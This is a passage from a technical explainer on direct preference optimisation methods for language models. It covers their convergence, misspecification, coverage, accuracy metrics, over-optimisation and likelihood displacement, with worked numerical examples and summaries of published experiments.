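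Here w_t(y) is the average win rate in round t, with a share λ of the opponents written by the current policy and the rest drawn from a fixed source. The parameter α sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 it never changes, and at α = 1 each round starts from the result of the last. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

If preferences form a cycle, this process may never settle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When the policy mostly writes A, the new comparisons favour C. Once it mostly writes C, they favour B, and then A again. Chen and colleagues find that if each preference holds with probability two thirds, all pairs come from the policy and the reference policy stays fixed, IPO oscillates when β is below 0.096. DPO oscillates at any β up to 0.385, including its usual default of 0.1. With α = 1, both oscillate at every β.

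They also give a condition that guarantees IPO converges whatever the preferences are. In this example, when the policy generates all the pairs and the reference policy is fixed, the condition holds for β above 0.144. Mixing in pairs from a fixed source lowers this threshold, while letting the reference policy follow the current policy raises it.

Strongly transitive preferences can lead to collapse instead, with nearly all the probability on one response. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. Each round of IPO at β = 1 adds 0.3 to the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If the reference policy stays fixed and uniform, every round starts over, so the policy produces A 57% of the time after any number of rounds. At α = 0.9, the log ratio approaches a limit of 3, where the policy produces A 95% of the time. At α = 1, the log ratio grows without limit, and the policy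 produces A 95% of the time after ten rounds and 99.8% after twenty.

With two responses, the source of the pairs makes no difference, because A's advantage is 0.3 against either opponent. With more responses, an improving policy also supplies stronger opponents, which can separate the best responses further. Chen and colleagues prove that if α is below 1 and some pairs still come from a fixed source, the policy never collapses completely. It can still come arbitrarily close as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. A more diverse initial reference policy doesn't prevent this near-collapse, because its influence fades over the rounds.

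They ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings with four responses to most prompts. Oscillation on cyclic preferences and concentration on strongly transitive ones both increased with α and λ/β, as predicted. The experiment used no language model, so it is weak evidence about actual training. The cycles also depended on how they built the preferences, because they compared each pair on one randomly chosen quality, so A could beat B on one quality while B beat C on another. Of the cases they kept, 118 were cyclic and 4,924 were strongly transitive, but these counts are weak evidence of how often people's overall preferences form cycles.

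### When the policy can't represent the reward

Even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the policy may not be able to represent their scores. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others too. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what DPO does in this situation. With unlimited judgements, its optimum minimises

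$$\sum_{y,\,y'} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \succ y') \,\big\|\, \hat{p}_\pi(y \succ y')\big)$$

where n(y, y′) is the number of times the data compare two responses, p is people's true preference and p̂ is the preference that the implicit rewards predict. They call this a projection, because it finds the closest point to the true reward among the implicit rewards that the policy class allows. If some policy predicts every preference correctly, each term is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the counts decide which errors to accept.

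Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts as the uniform distribution at θ = 0, with an expected reward of 1. Raising the probability of response 1 always lowers that of response 2, which has the highest reward.

Suppose the data compare only responses 1 and 3, and β = 10. People prefer response 1 by a margin of 1, and the policy's margin for this pair is βθ, so training ends at θ = 0.1. This value fits the data perfectly but makes the best response less likely. The table shows the result for different sets of pairs, with the RLHF objective in the last column.

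| Pairs in the data | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Only 2 and 3 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| All three equally often | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 1.014 | 1.008 |

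The best achievable value in the last column is about 1.009, and comparing responses 1 and 2 nearly reaches it. Comparing only 2 and 3 raises the reward most, but it moves the policy so far that the added penalty exceeds the added reward.

This can happen even when the data includes the other pairs. If 98% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3 and the other two pairs make up 1% each, the expected reward falls to 0.97, even with unlimited data. A separate reward model with a free score for each response would learn all three rewards correctly from the same comparisons, and RLHF would then reach the best policy in the class. This is an example of the advantage that Shi and colleagues found for the two-stage method when the policy class is limited and the reward model is not.

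A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, since a real model has billions of parameters and can fit most pairs separately. Gopalan and colleagues also derive most of their results for large β, where the policy barely moves. Still, the one-parameter example shows that the mix of pairs can change the optimum even with perfectly accurate labels and unlimited data.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It adds an extra number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the data, so that the fit no longer depends on the policy alone. Without a constraint, these numbers could explain all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only additions to the reward that wouldn't change the best policy under RLHF, at least for small movements from the reference policy:

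$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

In the three-response example, this requires δ to be the same for responses 1 and 2. Near the starting point, the policy's implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Adding δ to the first two gives βθ + δ, −βθ + δ and 0, which match the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 exactly when δ = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. This gives θ = −0.05, almost the best value for RLHF. Since the fit is exact, the counts no longer matter. Each pair must still appear, because if the data compared only responses 1 and 3, many combinations of θ and δ would fit equally well.

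The constraint is much harder to apply to a large model. The method adds two numbers for every preference pair, but the constraint has one equation for every trainable parameter. With billions of parameters and tens of thousands of pairs, probably only δ = 0 satisfies all the equations. Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each batch and keep δ from shrinking to zero. Their proof therefore doesn't directly apply to the version they tested on large models.

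AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve tested combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The three models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Training used either UltraFeedback or part of the benchmark that the model was tested on. Models were scored on how often they gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

They also had Llama 3.1 8B answer MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

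| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

A 12-point gain over DPO on a knowledge test is surprisingly large when the training data are general preferences. Some of the gain may come from the model using the expected answer format more reliably.

A better test of the explanation is to limit what the policy can learn. Gopalan and colleagues trained only a fraction of the layers, or only a small adapter in the last layer, with 20 random seeds per setting. They report that AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO in the most restricted settings, which fits their theory. But they used the same optimisation settings for all methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

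### Responses that the pairs don't cover

The remaining assumption is that the pairs cover every response the policy could produce. Azar and colleagues' example showed that if the pairs include only two of three possible responses, the third can have any probability without affecting the loss. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that this problem remains even if the implicit rewards themselves, not just the differences between them, are accurate for the responses in the data.

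Their construction has three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose training makes the implicit reward of both too low by the same small amount ε. Each of these two responses then has exp(−ε/β) times its correct probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so the rest goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives the third response a probability of about 10%, and an error of 0.1 gives it about 63%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite in both cases, because the reference policy never produces that response. Song and colleagues proved a similar result for IPO.

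RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded, as they are when developers clip or normalise them. If every score lies between −R and R, the KL divergence of the optimal policy is at most 2R/β. The KL penalty in RLHF is computed on responses that the policy itself generates, so it applies directly to any probability the policy puts on the third response. DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the data, so the loss doesn't show whether the policy has started to produce other responses.

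To turn this into a guarantee, Song and colleagues define *global coverage*. With pairs drawn from the reference policy, there must be a constant C such that every policy under consideration satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

If ε is the average squared error of the rewards on responses from the reference policy, DPO falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most order C√ε. RLHF has the same kind of bound, but C only needs to cover policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β.

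For language models, global coverage is extremely demanding. A policy could put all its probability on a single response, so C must be at least one divided by the lowest probability the reference policy gives to any response. If a 100-token response has a probability of one half for each token, C must already be at least about 10³⁰. The guarantee for RLHF can also be weak because, as Song and colleagues note, a limit on the KL divergence still allows the ratio for some responses to be exponentially large.

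Gopalan and colleagues object that the construction shows only that a bad policy can fit the data well, not that DPO would find it. They also point out that coverage isn't sufficient. In their one-parameter example, the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so C is 3, yet DPO can lower the expected reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Song and colleagues, which assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate, because a one-parameter policy can't meet that assumption. Good coverage and a sufficiently flexible policy are therefore separate requirements.

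In practice, the effect of training on unseen responses depends on how the model generalises. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses lie on a line, with the features of B halfway between those of A and C. People prefer B to A, and the data don't include C, the best response. Suppose that training from a uniform policy makes B e times as likely as A. The model learns a direction along the line, so C's log-probability relative to A rises twice as much as B's. The probabilities of A, B and C go from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. Training has correctly made C the most likely response, although C wasn't in the data, and has made both A and B less likely. If each response had its own parameter, the comparison of A and B would provide no information about C.

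Song and colleagues used their analysis to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is estimated on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. On TL;DR with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. Both results fit the theory, though a larger β would also have kept DPO closer to the reference policy and might have produced part of the gain.

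### How new pairs improve coverage

If people also judge new responses from the policy, coverage can improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this. The policy generates a batch of pairs, people judge them, DPO trains on that batch, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The reference policy in the loss stays the same throughout.

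If the starting model rarely writes good responses, most of its pairs compare two bad responses and contain little information about the good ones. Once training on the first batch has improved the policy somewhat, good responses appear more often in the second batch. The same number of judgements then gives a more accurate update, which improves the third batch further.

Kim and colleagues express this with a coverage constant C, which measures how poorly the starting policy covers the features that matter for the optimal one. In the worst case, any method that only uses pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error to ε. DPO with new pairs in each round needs about C log(1/ε). For an error of 0.1, these are 100C and 2.3C, ignoring constant factors. At a fixed batch size, the fast rate eventually stops, because noise in the judgements limits the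 precision of each update even with perfect coverage. Each batch must also contain at least about C comparisons, so a starting policy with poor coverage still requires more data, even with new pairs.

The benefit comes from better coverage, which careful selection of pairs can also provide. Kim and colleagues also describe a method that calculates before training which responses to compare, so that the pairs cover all relevant features. It combines these with pairs from the policy and needs only two rounds, however poor the starting policy's coverage. In theory, careful selection could therefore replace many rounds of new pairs. For a language model, the method would require knowing in advance which features matter.

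These results assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the optimal policy, which explains why they look much more favourable than the oscillation and collapse that Chen and colleagues found. Under both assumptions and with unlimited judgements, DPO has the same optimum whichever responses the policy writes, so repeated rounds with a fixed reference policy all reach that optimum. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, ten rounds produce the optimum for a β ten times smaller, and further rounds bring the policy closer to collapse. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, new pairs also change the optimum, and training may not converge even with a fixed reference policy.

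## What reward margins and preference accuracy measure in trained models

People who train a model with a direct objective can't see how close it is to the theoretical optimum, so they track numbers computed from the preference pairs, such as the average reward margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin. Because both numbers compare the policy with its reference policy, they can be high while the policy still gives many rejected responses a higher probability than the chosen ones.

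### Three measurements of one pair

Suppose the reference policy makes the chosen response 100 times less likely than the rejected one, a difference of 4.6 nats in log probability, and training shifts the log ratio 2 nats towards the chosen response. At β = 0.1, the reward margin is then 0.2, and the DPO loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598.

*Preference accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, so this pair counts as correct. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. This pair counts as incorrect under ranking accuracy because the rejected response is still 13.5 times as likely as the chosen one.

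Before training, every margin is zero, so preference accuracy is uninformative, while ranking accuracy equals that of the reference policy. Margins also scale with β. The same shift of 2 nats gives a margin of 0.2 at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 0.01, so comparing average margins between runs with different β is misleading.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two accuracies in practice, because people sample responses from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference policy. But they don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

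### Ranking accuracy of released models

Fourteen open models were tested on random samples of 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. On the HH test set, all 14 had a ranking accuracy between 45.5% and 46.7%, worse than guessing. The table shows two models before and after DPO, with the much older and smaller GPT-2 for comparison. Alpaca Farm contains instructions with several human ratings per pair, and Synthetic Instruct contains artificially generated pairs. "Per token" means that responses are ranked by their average log-probability per token.

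| Dataset | GPT-2 | Tulu 2 7B, before → after DPO | Zephyr 7B, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, whole response | 46.0% | 46.7% → 46.1% | 46.2% → 46.5% |
| HH, per token | 49.9% | 51.8% → 51.4% | 49.5% → 50.9% |
| Alpaca Farm, whole response | 40.2% | 41.9% → 42.1% | 41.5% → 42.1% |
| Alpaca Farm, per token | 50.2% | 53.2% → 53.4% | 54.5% → 54.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct, whole response | 65.9% | 77.8% → 77.7% | 78.9% → 79.6% |
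| Synthetic Instruct, per token | 81.5% | 94.3% → 94.4% | 94.3% → 95.1% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points, and each has a margin of error of up to 3 points. GPT-2 comes close to the much better models on HH and Alpaca Farm, so model quality can't be the main reason for the low scores there. Length explains much of the result, because chosen responses tend to be longer. On a dataset of Reddit answers, the models scored 23% to 25% on whole responses and 41% to 45% per token.

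The scores for UltraFeedback are even lower, at 1.2% to 1.8%, but Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model put all four responses in the right order, which random guessing would achieve 4.2% of the time.

### What perfect training would achieve

Chen and colleagues also worked out the ranking accuracy that a perfectly trained model would have. Let α be the share of people who prefer the chosen response. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data reveal α, the optimum of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

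$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer the chosen response in the pair where it starts out 100 times less likely than the rejected one. At β = 1, perfect training multiplies the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 4, so the chosen response remains 25 times less likely. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by about a million, so the chosen response ends up about 10,000 times more likely.

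They applied the formula to Alpaca Farm, which has four ratings per pair, with β from 0.01 to 10. For whole responses, the median ideal accuracy was between 93% and 99%, depending on the model, while the measured accuracies were 40% to 42%. They call this difference the alignment gap.

The gap mixes failure to fit the training pairs with failure to generalize to new ones, because the formula assumes perfect training on the test pairs, which the tested models may never have seen. Some of the ideal accuracies are also hard to explain. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote shifts the log-probability difference between two responses by only 0.69 nats. Yet the lowest ideal accuracy for Zephyr is 90%, although its reference policy orders only 41.5% of the pairs correctly. The reference policy would have to misorder almost half of all pairs by less than 0.69 nats, which is implausible for whole responses.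 At β = 0.1 the ideal accuracy should still be high, because a three-to-one vote shifts the difference by 11 nats and a unanimous one by 69.

### Why pairs rarely change order

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH, three times each, and examined how the models ranked the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misordered training pairs were in the right order when the validation loss was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Until then, training mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

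How hard a pair is to flip depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy makes the rejected response e^c times as likely as the chosen one, the trained policy orders the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

If the reference policy misorders a pair by 10 nats, the DPO loss on that pair at β = 0.1 must fall from 0.693 to 0.31 before the trained model orders it correctly. The loss must fall to 0.049 if the pair is misordered by 30 nats, and to 0.00005 if it is misordered by 100 nats. One can therefore identify the hard pairs before training using only the reference policy's probabilities.

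In one of the hardest pairs, a user thanks the assistant for help with choosing a VPN service. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 458 nats higher, so at β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the trained policy ranked the chosen response higher. After training, the average loss over three runs was 3.05, which corresponds to a margin of about −3. DPO had moved this pair in the wrong direction, so the pair also counted as wrong for preference accuracy.

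It isn't clear that the policy should reverse such an order. If every token has a probability of one half, a particular 150-token paragraph of advice has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. A policy could give useful advice 99.9% of the time and reply "You're welcome" only 0.1% of the time, and that paragraph would still be far less likely than the short reply. Ranking accuracy would count the pair as wrong even though the policy does what people prefer.

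The IPO target limits how large a misordering the loss is designed to correct. At β = 0.1 the target is a shift of 5 nats, so a pair that the reference policy misorders by more than 5 nats stays misordered even at zero loss. If the reference policy misorders a pair by 3 nats, any IPO loss below 4 on that pair guarantees the right order. A smaller β raises the limit. At β = 0.001, the value that worked best for IPO on the 8B model in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the target is 500 nats, though reaching it would take a very large change in the policy.

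### Is the equivalence with RLHF conditional?

Yang and colleagues treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent on the condition that the RLHF optimum has perfect ranking accuracy, meaning it orders every pair correctly. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, both methods reach the same policy even when this condition fails, as in the example with 80% agreement and β = 1. The optima differ in Yang and colleagues' proof only because it treats each judgement as certain.

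Yang and colleagues accept in their appendices that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy prefers, and that RLHF can also end up preferring the rejected one. They argue that in RLHF this results from an explicit trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, whereas in DPO the loss curve doesn't show that it has happened.

They are right that a pair can have a growing margin and a falling loss while its order stays wrong, and this is the useful part of their result. They also argue that DPO gets stuck in this state because a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows. How much this matters depends on how far behind the preferred response starts. At β = 0.1, a pair that started 4.6 nats behind still has a gradient weight of 0.39 when the two responses become equally probable, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. For a pair that started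 47 nats behind, the weight at that point is only 0.009.

Differences of that size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM, the standard deviation of the reference policy's log ratio was 46.7 nats. Yang and colleagues report that their condition fails for 45.5% of these pairs at β = 0.1. But the reward gap hardly affects their calculation. The average correction from the reward is 0.2 nats, which at this β means a reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time with a gap that small. The 45.5% is therefore almost the same as the share of pairs that the reference policy misorders. If the typical gap were 3, which corresponds to people preferring the chosen response 95% of the time, and the log ratios were roughly normally distributed, the condition would fail for about 23% of pairs.

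### A loss that asks for the right order

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for ranking the training pairs correctly to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this becomes the DPO loss with a separate offset for each pair, as in ODPO:

$$\Delta = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

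The offset is larger for pairs that the reference policy considers unlikely. If the formula is taken literally and both responses have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the offset at γ = 0.25 is 5 × 10²⁹. This is far too large, because every pair would keep its full gradient weight throughout training, much as in the unlikelihood baseline that produced strings of "when", and the exact value of γ would make no difference. But γ did seem to matter in the experiments, where length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were about 26% at γ = 0.1 and 0.15 and 31% to 34% between 0.2 and 0.4. The code therefore probably uses average probabilities per token or some other scale.

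On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, its win rate was 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, with margins of error of about 2 points. These gains are small, and the baselines may be weak, since Jang and colleagues reported 46.6% for DPO on AlpacaEval with the same starting model and preference pairs also labelled by ArmoRM.

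The differences were much larger with a deliberately bad reference policy. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from part of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the rest. They used GPT-4.1 to judge the results because the benchmark's usual judge was no longer available.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs misordered by the reference | DPO, length-controlled win rate | CPO, length-controlled win rate |
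|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

Under CPO, the share of pairs with a positive margin but the wrong order rose early in training and then fell quickly, while under DPO many pairs stayed that way. This fits the proposed explanation, but a simpler one is possible. Any method that moves further from a bad reference policy should do better, and a smaller β might have helped DPO in the same way.

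### From a low loss to high accuracy

The DPO loss is a smooth stand-in for counting mistakes, so a low enough loss must imply high preference accuracy. Wills and colleagues use a standard result from the theory of classification to say how low. Let P be the preference accuracy, with half credit for margins of zero, and P* the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach. P* is below 100% wherever people disagree. If 80% of people agree on every pair, it is 80%. The bound is

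$$P^* - P \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

where the excess loss is again the gap to the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. An excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points. The bound isn't merely cautious. Suppose that 57% of people prefer one response in every pair, and the policy's implicit rewards predict just under 50%. The excess loss is then about 0.01, and the accuracy is 43% instead of 57%. When preferences are close, a tiny error in the loss is enough to put the margin on the wrong side of zero. A guarantee of staying within 1 point of the best accuracy requires an excess loss of 0.00005.

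A training curve doesn't show the excess loss, because the lowest possible loss depends on how much people disagree. Wills and colleagues therefore bound the excess loss with several terms, which cover the limits of the network, preferences that no scores can fit (the triangle-curl) and the limited number of pairs. The sampling terms, which cover the limited number of pairs, are large at realistic dataset sizes. With 64,000 pairs, scores limited to between −3 and 3 and a confidence of 95%, one of them alone is 0.064, which allows a shortfall of 36 points. Real models may do much better than this worst case, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

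Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, follow the margins themselves during training. They analyse a simplified model in which every response is a single token and only the last layer learns. The margin of pair j then grows at a rate

$$\dot m_j \;\propto\; \beta^2 \sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\; s_{ij}\; g_i^{\top} g_j$$

The vector g is the model's internal representation of a prompt. The factor s is 2 if two pairs have the same chosen and rejected tokens, 0 if they share no tokens, and −2 if the tokens are the same but the labels are reversed. A training pair therefore raises the margin of another pair if their prompts and preferences are both similar or both opposed, and lowers it if one is similar and the other opposed. The equation also holds for pairs outside the training data, so what the policy learns about a new prompt depends on whether the dataset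 contains related prompts.

Im and Li then assume that the prompts fall into pairs of clusters, one pair per concept, and that the concepts are at right angles to one another in the representation. If the clusters are tight and contain enough samples, then with high probability all training margins are positive, between 0.03 and 1.1, after a limited amount of training. They also bound the error on new pairs by 2KQ²e^(−Q^(1/4)/6), for K concepts and Q samples per cluster. Even with a single concept, this simplified bound stays above 100% until each cluster has more than 5 billion samples, so it gives no useful limit on the error for a real dataset.

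The more useful prediction is that each pair's margin grows more slowly when the data covers more concepts, because a smaller share of the other pairs is related to it. An experiment tested this by training all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits from Anthropic's persona data, in which the model says yes or no to statements that fit or contradict a trait such as risk aversion. Margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly as the number of traits increased. This is limited evidence about ordinary chat data, because yes-or-no answers avoid the problems of length and wording that come with longer responses.

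### Do these measures predict better responses?

These measures do not necessarily reflect what the policy writes. As in the three-response example by Azar and colleagues, a policy can move most of its probability to a reply, even a nonsensical one, that appears in no preference pair, without changing the loss, the margins or either accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia-2.8B during DPO training on HH. To measure response quality, they had GPT-4 compare 500 of the model's responses with those of the reference policy. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

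This is a form of *over-optimisation*, in which a proxy keeps improving after the quality it stands for has begun to decline. Bai and colleagues saw the same effect with a separate reward model. In the DPO run, the loss on held-out pairs was still falling when the win rate declined, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss came after the one with the best win rate.

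A second experiment varied the influence of the reference policy by multiplying its part of the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when the factor was at least 1.25, and often in opposite directions when it was smaller. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins when the model is far from the reference policy damages abilities it acquired in pre-training. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so the point at which the two measures stop moving together could be quite different for other models and datasets.

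In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that aims directly at the right order. They changed the loss so that a pair misordered by the reference policy has a positive margin only once the trained policy orders it correctly. This version had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. They give no score for ordinary DPO with that judge and the original reference policy, so the result doesn't show whether the change helped. It does suggest that CPO worked at least partly for reasons other than ordering more pairs correctly.

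The implicit reward can also be used to judge new responses, for example to label pairs for another round of training. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Lin, Seto and colleagues, the implicit reward generalises significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the data differ from the training distribution. High preference accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that the implicit reward can judge other kinds of responses, including those the policy starts to write as it moves away from the data.

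## Why chosen responses can become less likely during training

The reward margin depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it can grow while both become less likely. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.3 if the chosen response gains 1 nat of log-probability and the rejected response loses 2. It is also 0.3 if the chosen response loses 1 nat and the rejected response loses 4.

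Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for this fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even though training has reduced the loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows a similar fall on test pairs, which were not used in training.

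If the chosen and rejected responses together lose probability, other responses must gain the same amount, because probabilities add up to 1. Whether this is harmful depends on which responses gain it.

### Interference between the two gradients

A DPO step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, but both depend on the same parameters, so each push also moves the other response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the combined effect. With g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes them by about

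$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w^{\top} g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(g_w^{\top} g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where C is a positive number that includes the learning rate, β and the weight of the pair. The inner product of the two gradients measures how much a push on one response moves the other.

Suppose the squared lengths of g_w and g_l are 1 and 4. With an inner product of 0.5, the chosen response gains 0.5C and the rejected one loses 3.5C. With an inner product of 1.5, the chosen response loses 0.5C and the rejected one loses 2.5C. The gap between them widens in both cases. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely instead, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall.

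When the chosen and rejected responses share text, their gradients overlap. If the responses differ only in one word in the middle, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel up to that word. At that word, training makes the chosen word more likely and the rejected word less likely. After it, training pushes each shared token up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, although the two contexts are nearly identical. If the model gives a shared token a probability of 90% after the chosen word and 80% after the rejected one, the upward push on its logit (the raw score behind its probability) is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. If both pushes carry over fully between the two contexts, the token becomes less likely in both. A longer shared ending adds more of these losses.

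Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The log-probability of the chosen answer rose when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". They report that Pal and colleagues also observed in 2024 that chosen responses become less likely when the two responses differ by only a few edits.

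### Similar meanings and internal representations

Displacement can also occur when the chosen and rejected responses share no text. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a statement and had them answer in one token. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

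| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Forms of "yes"; "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah"; other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; other forms of "sure" |

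Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the probability goes to other forms of "yes", because the answer hasn't changed. They call it catastrophic when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it output "Yes".

Yuan and colleagues proved that the chosen response becomes more likely when each response is a single token, but their proof assumes that only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues also allow the model's internal state to change. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of this state and a vector for the token. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction from the "Never" vector to the "No" vector, which raises the logits most for tokens whose vectors lie furthest in that direction.

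Suppose the three tokens lie on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, and the model starts with 80% on "No" and 10% on each of the others. Moving the state by 1.5 makes "No" 4.5 times as likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss. But "No" falls from 80% to 28% and "Never" to 1%, while "Yes" rises to 71%. The geometry is the same as in Song and colleagues' example, where training made an unseen response more likely, except that here the response at the end of the line, "Yes", is the worst one.

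For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w^{\top} H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

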